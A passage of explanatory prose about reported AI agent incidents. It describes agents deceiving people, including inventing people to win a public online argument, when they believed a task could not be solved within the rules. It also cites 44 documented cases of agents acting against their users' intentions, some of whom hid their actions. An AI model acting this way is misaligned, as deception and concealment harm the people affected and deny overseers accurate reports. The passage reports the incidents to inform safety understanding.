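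The agents in these incidents also had a different kind of motive. According to AISI, its agents were trying to complete a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made them believe they couldn't solve it within the rules. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood they were affecting real people. Deception helped with the task, but the agents weren't trying to keep a clean record over months, since an agent that invents people to win an argument on a public website has accepted a high chance that somebody will notice.

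In other cases, agents made more effort to conceal their actions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, as described by The Decoder, documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they actively tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a great deal of non-public information for the report. Someone eventually noticed each of the 44 incidents. Incidents in which every step looked normal would be the least likely to be noticed and included, so the report can't show how rare they are.
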